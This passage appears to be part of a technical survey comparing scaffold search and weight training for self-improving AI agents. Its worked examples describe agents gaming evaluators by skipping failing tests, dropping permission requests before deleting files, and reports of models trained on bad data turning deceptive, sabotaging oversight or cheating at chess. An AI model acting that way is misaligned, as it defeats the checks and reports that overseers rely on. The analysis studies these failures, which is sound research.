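| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Part of the later gain came from learning the format, so the zeros exaggerate the progress. In the last row, which is the most demanding comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment still shows that the search can replace the hand adaptation, which is useful.

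Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They transferred the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and froze their improvement code. Within 50 iterations, the transferred hyperagents produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the initial hyperagent made no progress. Transferring only the improvement code gave a score of 0.62, and transferring only the task code gave 0.10. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the improvement code, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed.

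One hyperagent wrote itself a tracker that compared the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five. A stored note recorded that version 55 was accurate but too harsh on papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

The head start didn't last when the transferred and initial hyperagents could both keep changing everything for 200 iterations. They reached 0.64 and 0.61, again with no significant difference. This is evidence that a search can learn to search faster, but not that its progress keeps accelerating.

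### What an accepted change looks like

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates the proposer from the agent and gives the proposer much more to read. The proposer is Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running the Opus 4.6 model. It can open the code, scores and rollouts of every earlier candidate, and in one run it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

In a text-classification experiment, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the rollouts, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had summaries as well. Lee and colleagues tested only one proposer, but *HERO* (2026) has since used Meta-Harness as a comparison method, with GPT-5 as the proposer.

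In one search log, the proposer used its reading to explain two low scores. The agent it was modifying carries out command-line tasks from the TerminalBench-2 benchmark. The first two candidates combined plausible bug fixes with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting agent. The proposer concluded that the agent was deleting things it still needed. When it restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes, the score was only 1.1 points below the starting agent's, which supports that explanation.

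Three more candidates fell short. The seventh, which became the best of the run, kept the existing logic and added about 80 lines that list the available files, programming languages and other software before the model's first turn.

For the bug-repair agent, a search might accept a smaller change of the same sort. In this invented example, a minus sign marks a line that the change removes and a plus sign marks one that it adds:

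```diff
-INSTRUCTIONS = "Fix the bug."
+INSTRUCTIONS = "Fix the bug. Change as few files as you can."

 def repair(bug_report):
-    return model(INSTRUCTIONS + bug_report)
+    setup = run_command("ls; python --version", timeout=15)
+    patch = model(INSTRUCTIONS + setup + bug_report)
+    result = run_tests(patch)
+    if result.failed:
+        patch = model(INSTRUCTIONS + setup + bug_report + result.log)
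+    return patch
```

The old agent submitted its first patch without testing it. The new one looks at the project folder and the Python version, runs the tests, and makes a second attempt if they fail. Only these lines were changed. The model's weights are the same, but it will now receive different text. Anyone who knows Python can follow the new order of steps, but it is harder to predict how the model will respond to the extra sentence in its instructions, as the request to clean up showed.

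On TerminalBench-2, the final Meta-Harness scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built scaffold it extended. The difference is one or two of the 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final score, though they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. The result is better evidence that a search can match skilled engineers than that it can surpass them.

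### What stays fixed

The systems differ in how much of the improvement process they can alter:

| System | What can change | What writes the change | What stays fixed besides the weights and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | A model with a standing request | Tools, control code and the selection rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and control code | The parent agent | The routine that decides what to improve, and the choice of parent |
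| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the code for making changes | The parent agent | The choice of parent, in the main experiments |
| Meta-Harness | The scaffold around another model | A separate coding agent | The proposer and its instructions |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the weights fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine because training the model would have required much more computation and made the system more complex.

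The evaluator stays fixed because an agent that could edit its own test might raise its score just by making the test easier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping evaluation outside a hyperagent's control makes the experiments more stable and safer. They acknowledge that hiding the final test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it sees during the search.

A search with a fixed evaluator can still optimize for a bad goal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly and include everything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt had irrelevant remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the instruction on how to format the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder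 from that instruction instead of a number.

Some newer work relaxes both limits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a model that both solves tasks and edits its own scaffold, while training changes its weights. The model can also repair the code that evaluates it. Scores from before and after such a repair don't measure the same thing, so researchers need a separate test that the model can't edit.

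## What each kind of loop selects for

**Selection pressure** is whatever makes a loop more likely to keep one change than another. It comes partly from the evaluator, which ranks the attempts, and partly from how the loop generates changes, because it can't keep a change it never tries. A loop that modifies weights and one that searches over scaffolds can therefore use the same evaluator and still produce different agents.

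### How a reward moves the weights

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually follows the policy-gradient rule. The model writes its output one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. After a rollout τ, the rule changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η · A(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is a token the model wrote, sₜ is the text before it, and η is the size of the step. The **advantage** A(τ) measures how much better the rollout scored than expected. ∇ denotes a list with one entry per weight, where each entry is the rate at which the log of the token's probability rises as that weight increases.

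If the advantage is positive, training adjusts every weight that influenced the rollout to make the same output more likely, with the largest changes to the most influential weights. If the advantage is negative, it adjusts them in the opposite direction. The calculation uses the tokens and the score, so nobody has to describe the strategy. Training can therefore strengthen a faint habit spread over millions of weights as readily as one that a person could describe in a sentence.

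GRPO, the method that GEPA's developers used as their comparison, works out the advantage within a group. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, attempt i out of G at the same task gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

GRPO adapts an older method, PPO, which trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. It also caps the credit for shifting a token's probability too far in one update, and it penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. These limits slow the learning of both good and bad strategies. In the iterative version, training replaces the reference copy with the current model at the start of each iteration, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the model can end up from the original.

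Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent read the wrong file, wrote a rude comment and then fixed the bug, training reinforces all three. Over many attempts the irrelevant parts tend to cancel out, but only if they are no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, which assigns credit more precisely but requires a judge that can grade single steps.

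### One exploit in eight attempts

Suppose the bug-repair agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. The evaluator gives 1 if the test report contains "0 failed", and 0 otherwise. Seven patches don't work. In the eighth attempt, the agent marks the failing test as one to skip, and the report reads "0 failed, 1 skipped". The bug is still there, but the attempt scores 1. The advantages are:

- mean = 1/8 = 0.125
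- standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331
- exploit: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65
- each of the others: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The next update makes skipping more likely and the seven honest failures less likely, even if nobody has noticed the evaluator's flaw. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantages depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. If it divides the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight, the advantages are 2.47 and −0.35.

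A toy model with one adjustable number, z, shows how this builds up. The agent skips the test with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which starts at one in eight. Averaged over the group, the policy-gradient rule adds η√(p(1 − p)) to z, where η is the step size. With η = 1, p rises from 12.5% to 16.6% after one update. If every later group contains skips in proportion to p, p reaches 53% after five updates and 90% after ten. The speed means little because the step size is arbitrary, but p rises with any positive step size.

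The advantages change as the exploit spreads:

| Attempts that skip the test | Advantage of skipping | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

In the top row, all eight attempts fail, so the rewards contain nothing to learn from. A weight loop can reinforce the exploit only after the agent happens to use it, which may not take long. If the agent skips a test once in 1,000 attempts, a single group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including a skip, but 500 groups have a 98% chance. In the bottom row, training no longer strengthens the habit, but it doesn't weaken it either.

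GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. A lone success among G attempts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), or 7.9 with the 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when a group is nearly unanimous. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this shrinks the advantage nearly threefold for one success in eight. If that success were an exploit, it would still get 0.875 and the other attempts −0.125, so training would move in the same direction with a smaller step.

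*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the same effect for large groups. When a task's success rate is p, GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. The extra weight is useful if the rare success is a breakthrough on a hard problem, but GRPO gives the same weight to an exploit that succeeds equally rarely.

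The update rule can also add its own bias. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a failed 2,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 200-token attempt. *What Broke & Why* warns that this favours long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO changes the averaging to remove that bias.

### What a scaffold change has to get past

In a scaffold search, the proposer has to think of a change and write it down, and the frozen model usually has to be able to carry it out. A change that fails at either step never scores well, even if the idea behind it is useful.

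The proposer also assigns credit when it decides which step of a rollout caused the failure. This can be far more precise than giving every token the same advantage, but the diagnosis may be wrong. *VACE* (Qi, He et al., 2026) tested 44 scaffold changes that its proposer had based on recorded attempts, comparing each new scaffold with the old one on a separate set of tasks, using the same model. Of these changes, 25 raised the score, 17 lowered it and two left it the same. One change cut accuracy from 60.4% to 49.1%.

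A proposer could draw a sensible lesson from a failure that the agent didn't cause. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, audited 74 tasks that agents often failed on a tool-use benchmark. The audit reports identified problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but they also identified a fault in the agent in only 35. Hu chose tasks that had many failures, so these figures don't measure the quality of the benchmark as a whole.

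Training can change which scaffold changes a model proposes. In *Evo²* (2026), one model writes scaffold changes and learns from their results, while the model that performs the tasks stays fixed. Gradient updates make the proposer more likely to write the kinds of changes that scored well before. The changes are still text or code, but the reason the proposer chose them may be in its weights.

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives a clear example of a frozen model that couldn't carry out a reasonable idea. A 2-billion-parameter model was given problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and at first 96% of its responses hit the length limit. A scaffold search using Meta-Harness tried capping response length, limiting the number of turns and adding a step to recover a final answer. The best result was two correct answers in 480 attempts (0.42%). Training the weights taught the model to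 write shorter responses, and it reached 15.42%.

Scaffold changes helped more after one short round of training. A search that used 4,608 rollouts then raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. With the original weights, a search with ten times as many rollouts raised it only from 0% to 0.6%.

On questions that the agent had to answer by searching Wikipedia, each loop made the most progress on the part of the task it could directly change. Scaffold search did much better overall, matching the best accuracy of weight training with 5.79% as many rollouts, though this count leaves out the proposer's own computation. By changing how many documents come back and how the model sees them, scaffold search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while training improved it only modestly. Training was better at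 getting the answer out of a retrieved document, with a peak of 80% compared with 57% for scaffold search.

The frozen model matters less when the scaffold's code can perform a step without calling it. For example, a scaffold that drops any test after its second failure would exploit the flawed evaluator without relying on the model to do so.

### The same exploit in a prompt search

If the bug-repair agent skips a failing test in one attempt out of eight, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the three rollouts GEPA's proposer reads will include the exploit. The proposer then has to attribute the point to the skipped test rather than the patch, and turn this into an instruction, perhaps "If a test still fails after two attempts, mark it as skipped." The model has to follow the instruction, which it might refuse. Finally, the new prompt has to raise the score on the three tasks and do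 well on the selection set.

An exploit that gets this far has a good chance of being selected, because the flaw is in the evaluator and the exploit works on the selection tasks too. Testing on separate tasks removes prompts that only suit a few examples, but it doesn't remove an exploit that works on every task. If the proposer detects the flaw and writes "Never skip a failing test" instead, the agent loses the points it gained by skipping, and GEPA discards the new prompt.

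The proposer can also write an exploit by accident. An instruction such as "Skip tests that have nothing to do with the bug report" sounds harmless, but the agent may interpret it broadly and skip relevant tests too. If the score rises, the search keeps the prompt even though nobody has noticed the flaw. Requiring changes to be written in words therefore rules out strategies that nobody can phrase, but it can still let through an exploit whose description sounds innocent.

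The weight loop reinforces the exploit immediately, but only slightly. The prompt search may fail to select it many times, but one sentence accepted into the prompt can take the agent from skipping one test in eight to skipping nearly every failing test.

### A system that changes both layers

The company Hexo Labs published *SIA*, the system whose Feedback-Agent changes both scaffold and weights, in May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the part of the Feedback-Agent. The agent that it improves uses gpt-oss-120b, a model with openly available weights, and stores its training in an adapter. The system worked on three tasks:

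- LawBench, which asks for the correct criminal charge, out of 191, for a Chinese court case.
- A program for graphics processors, called a kernel, that performs one operation used in predicting the shapes of proteins. The score is 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds.
- Filling in missing values in measurements of gene activity in single cells. The score compares the result with the true values.

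These are the results, with higher scores better throughout:

| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Kernel | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Scaffold search produced about two thirds of the total gain on LawBench and four fifths on gene activity, but almost none of the gain in the kernel score. hexo-ai's code page, *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, advertises a 502% improvement on the gene task, but the agent achieved most of that with its original weights.

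*SIA* concludes from the last column that weight updates build "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". The gene task is a poor example. The gain there came from two lines of code that set negative values to zero and rounded everything to whole numbers, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional number of copies of a molecule. Scaffold search never proposed this fix in this run, but any scaffold could contain it. The result therefore shows a limit of the proposer's search. *SIA* doesn't report a direct test of this, which would be to add the two lines to the old scaffold and run it with the old weights.

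The kernel result is stronger evidence for weight training. Scaffold search cut the running time only to 12,483 microseconds, and weight training then cut it to 1,017. Most early kernels were useless, so the Feedback-Agent chose a training method that concentrates on the best attempts and weights each attempt in proportion to exp(r/β). With β at 0.2, the exploit in the eight-attempt example would get over 95% of the weight. Training clearly found something that scaffold search had missed, but a finished kernel is code that a developer could paste into a prompt or save as a tool, and earlier work had already produced one that ran in 1,161 microseconds.

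Another problem is that the Feedback-Agent started with scaffold search in all three tasks and turned to the weights once progress stalled. The final column therefore reflects extra computation as well as weight updates. No run spent the same extra computation on more scaffold search, perhaps with a new proposer, and none trained the weights from the start. The stall is some evidence that more of the same search wouldn't have helped much.

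For LawBench, *SIA* describes the training rollouts as programs run against the test split, and it reports accuracy on the same split. The increase from 50.0% to 70.1% may therefore include some fitting to those cases.

An abstract for *SIA-W*, an earlier or parallel version, reports smaller gains over scaffold search alone. The gain is 16 percentage points on LawBench, compared with 20 in the full paper, and 19% on gene activity, compared with 20%. Kernel running time falls by 19% instead of 92%. The abstract doesn't give the running times, so it isn't clear whether scaffold search did better in that version or training did worse.

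Qi and colleagues later ran some of the missing comparisons. They borrowed the order used in *SIA*, but with their own methods for training and for changing the scaffold. They used a model with 9 billion parameters on questions about office documents and on business tasks such as marketing and finance:

| Method | Documents | Business tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Scaffold only | 35.3% | 61.6% |
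| Weights only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Scaffold first, then weights | 40.7% | 65.4% |
| Alternating, every scaffold change kept | 40.7% | 68.3% |
| Alternating, scaffold changes tested first | 45.3% | 75.2% |

Training after scaffold search beats scaffold search alone here too. But weight training without scaffold search does about as well, so a comparison like the one in *SIA* can't show that the combination matters. Each row comes from one trained agent, tested three times on 109 document questions and 71 business tasks. The small differences mean little, but the last row's lead is harder to attribute to chance in the tests.

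Kim and colleagues matched the budgets for training and scaffold search and alternated short rounds of the two. This beat the better of the two single methods by 8 to 10 percentage points on search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. In mathematics it reached 24.8%, compared with 15.4% for training alone. They chose each method's best version by its score on the test tasks, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. The two studies support the claim that the gains from changing weights and scaffold can add to each other, but they don't show that the weights acquired knowledge that no scaffold could hold.

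### Two optimisers and one evaluator

*SIA* also warns that when both loops pursue the same score, they can settle on a combination of scaffold and model that scores well with the evaluator but works badly elsewhere. The warning builds on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Scaffold search selects scaffolds that help the current model score well. Training then adapts the model to that scaffold, and the next search adapts the scaffold to the new model.

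Take the bug-repair agent again, with the same flawed evaluator. This time the original scaffold removes all skip markers before the final test run, so skipping doesn't pay. These invented scores show the four possible combinations:

| Scaffold | Model tries to repair the bug | Model skips failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removes skip markers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leaves skip markers in | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent starts at the top left. Training alone won't teach it to skip, because that would lower its score to 0.1. Scaffold search alone gains nothing by leaving the markers in. But if the search drops the clean-up step, perhaps to save time, the score stays at 0.4, so the search may keep the change. Training can then raise the score to 0.9 by teaching the agent to skip. At that point, neither loop can raise the score by changing only its own part. This is a Nash equilibrium, which can be stable without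 being good for the user.

If the scaffold without the clean-up step ties with the old one, the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep it, while GEPA would reject it. Qi and colleagues also keep the old scaffold after a tie. Rejecting ties helps only if the scores are accurate. With few test tasks, a harmless-looking change may appear to raise the score by luck.

*SIA* reports no experiment in which this kind of joint exploitation occurred. The closest case in Kim and colleagues involved luck rather than a flawed evaluator. In one mathematics run, they allowed only two rounds of scaffold proposals before each return to training. The search accepted a scaffold whose score was inflated by chance, training adapted the model to that mistake, and the run became so unstable that they stopped it.

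There is better evidence that the scaffold and the model come to depend on each other. *HarnessForge* (2026) combined scaffolds and trained adapters from different rounds on a tool-use benchmark. The final scaffold averaged 71.9% with earlier adapters, the final adapter averaged 71.1% with earlier scaffolds, and matched pairs did substantially better. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) also concludes that a scaffold optimised for one model comes to depend on how that model plans and acts, so later training can make the two work less well together. *Co-Harness* (2026) adds that changing the weights changes which scaffold edits are worth making.

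This kind of dependence fits the warning but doesn't prove exploitation. An agent trained with one search tool may do worse with another without having exploited anything. To tell whether it has, researchers need a measure that neither loop has optimised, which systems that change both weights and scaffold often lack. In *HarnessX* (2026), scaffold search and training learn from the same stored rollouts, scored by the same fixed verifier. Adding training raised the best success rate from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. If the verifier had a flaw, these scores would include any points gained by exploiting it.

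Qi and colleagues' check has the same limit. They test each new scaffold on separate tasks, which caught the 17 harmful changes. But they score those tasks with the same evaluator, so a scaffold that made it easier to skip failing tests would pass.

### Behaviour that the evaluator doesn't score

Neither loop selects for a quality that its evaluator doesn't measure. Suppose that of eight attempts at the hard bug, one repairs it, one skips the test and the other six fail. The first two both score 1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 1.73. A scaffold search would likewise rank a prompt that produces repairs equal to one that produces skipped tests if their scores matched.

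Unmeasured behaviour can still change, as when the agent stops asking permission before it deletes files. If the agent happens to delete files without asking in several successful attempts, training reinforces that habit along with everything else it did in them. In a scaffold search, the proposer may drop the instruction to ask while shortening the prompt, without lowering the score. If waiting for permission uses up steps that the agent needs for the repair, both loops tend to select against asking.

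Changing the evaluator changes what both loops select for. If it gives −1 for a skipped test, and the other seven attempts still score 0, the exploit's advantage goes from 2.65 to −2.65. A prompt that forbids skipping may now survive the scaffold search. But the seven failed patches each get an advantage of 0.38, so training reinforces them.

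## How long a change lasts and where it acts

The consequences of an accepted change depend on its **duration** and its **reach**. Duration is how long the change stays in the agent, whether for one model call, one task, all later tasks, or a series of successor versions. Reach is the set of situations in which the change affects what the agent does. Zhou and colleagues' measure δ(x) compares the choices of the old and new agents in a situation x, so reach can be defined more exactly as every x where δ(x) is clearly above zero.

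Suppose a company uses one model to run its bug-repair agent and to answer customers' emails. The agent's reports are too long, so a scaffold search adds "Keep explanations short" to the repair prompt. The emails stay the same, because the email program never loads that prompt. If a weight loop instead trains the model on short reports, and the company uses the new checkpoint for both jobs, the emails may get shorter too.

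A scaffold change acts only where its code runs or its text reaches the model, but a standing prompt goes into every call the agent makes. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes two methods that put lessons from command-line tasks into an agent's prompt. On SWE-bench, which has different tasks, the lessons were still in every call. The agents used 11% to 29% more tokens than the starting agent and solved fewer problems.

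A weight change is present in every call to the new checkpoint, whatever the scaffold, and an adapter is present in every call that loads it. But a change can be present in every call and make no visible difference to most answers, so researchers have to measure how widely it affects them.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of ordinary programming requests answered with insecure Python code and no warning about the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated ones is called **emergent misalignment**.

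*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that experiment. One used the same requests with secure code. The other used the insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither made the model misbehave on the standard test questions, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the code looked like a betrayal of the user.

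The often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each to complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate this effect from the general degradation caused by extra training. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did in one of their two runs.

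The misalignment also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps during runs of about 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early could therefore keep a change narrow, if someone tests for misalignment and knows when to stop. A loop that keeps training after the task score levels off has a higher risk of misalignment.

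These experiments trained models to imitate bad examples, whereas many weight loops use rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested both methods. Imitating bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than imitating insecure code. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Wang and colleagues then trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared in many of the subject areas, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy.

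So training with a bad evaluator can give a model faults beyond the one the evaluator rewards. The effect of ordinary reward hacking was milder. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems showed no broad misalignment on the main test, though they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on passages by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers less common. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit the bad examples. That character would then also influence the model's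 answers to the questions about money.

Broad effects can be hard to find, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to format the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. With the same new weights in use for both questions, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

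The existence of the effect is better established than its size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that these percentages depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. It tested eight open models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect very sensitive to small details of the training data.

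Text in a prompt can also have broad effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which putting examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt, without any training, led to misaligned answers on other subjects 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. An agent that saved bad advice in its memory could start misbehaving on other subjects too, but only in calls that load that advice.

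### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training data at least contains something bad. **Subliminal learning** shows that a trait can spread through data that never mentions it. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and software throws away any output that contains anything else.
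3. A student model, starting from the same base model as the teacher, trains on the numbers without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl", but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favours cats. A student trained with the smallest possible adapter answered "cat" 87% of the time, while one whose weights were all free to change did so 3% of the time. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened the effect in bigger adapters. These results are surprising because small adapters and penalties are common ways to keep training from disturbing the rest of a model. Feng and colleagues suspect that these limits push training towards simple solutions,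 and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning peaks at medium adapter sizes and disappears without adapters. Feng and colleagues found no such peak once they tuned the learning rate separately for each size. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights, so it doesn't require adapters.

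Nief and colleagues also found that a trait stored in the weights can appear mainly under the scaffold used in training. They trained a Qwen model, with its usual system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Similarly, the insecure-code models misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

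Part of this apparent narrowness may come from the test. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still put the teacher's animal into stories and everyday advice. They recommend measuring both kinds of response.

Subliminal learning can transfer skills and conditional behaviors as well as preferences. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, which trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the prompts with men's names.

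The third case is closer to reward hacking. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of harmless teachers. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the tokens it chose, which gave them much more information than the numbers alone.

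The original experiments found transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model, which there is a theoretical reason to expect. If the two start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's. Tang and colleagues tested how strict the requirement is. With identical starting models of 160 million parameters, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than every control student, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Weak transfer occurred even between different model designs, so a shared base isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger.

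*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's prompt shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student's training reproduces this shift. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so another model gains little from it. This explanation works well for simple preferences, but less well for one of the skills in *Beyond Owls*, predicting the outputs of a small random network. For that skill, adding a single direction matched the student's performance on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

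When a weight loop trains a model on its own outputs, the teacher and student are versions of one model, so they usually meet the shared-base condition. A developer who filters the outputs for visible faults could still pass on a trait that doesn't show in them.

### What later training overwrites

A weight change lasts until more training alters the weights behind it or the developer switches to another checkpoint. More training can remove unwanted changes, but it can also remove ones the developer wanted to keep, as when SEAL gradually forgot earlier passages.

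Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had misaligned and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

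The speed of this recovery may be an artifact of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports almost instant recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Afterwards, the model looked normal on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for a Python string, it still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, although the rate was only 0.41%. The later training mostly narrowed the range of situations where the change appeared, and it persisted in those that didn't resemble the new examples.

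### Moving a scaffold to another model

Scaffold text stays the same until a person or the loop edits it, and it can still be used after the model it was written for is replaced. An adapter usually can't, because its numbers are only meaningful when added to the weights it was trained with.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They took the best agent from the SWE-bench search, replaced its model, and ran it without any further changes. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

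| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, and helped the newer Claude model more than the one it had evolved with. The gain with o3-mini was a third of the gain with the original model. The improvements also carried over to other tasks. The agent that Zhang and colleagues had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

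Other scaffolds have transferred less well between models. *VERSE* (2026) took ten scaffolds that had evolved with a small model on software tasks, gave them to a different model, and found an average benefit close to zero. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in a command, still helped, but those for the small model's own quirks didn't. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

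The successful transfers don't follow an obvious rule. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a scaffold evolved with a Qwen model on simulated household tasks had a 68.81% success rate with Google's Gemma, but only 49.54% with a model that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. *Evo-Harness* (2026) found that written skills from one model can help another if the second model can follow them. The effect of a scaffold change after a model swap therefore depends on whether the change addressed the task or the old model.

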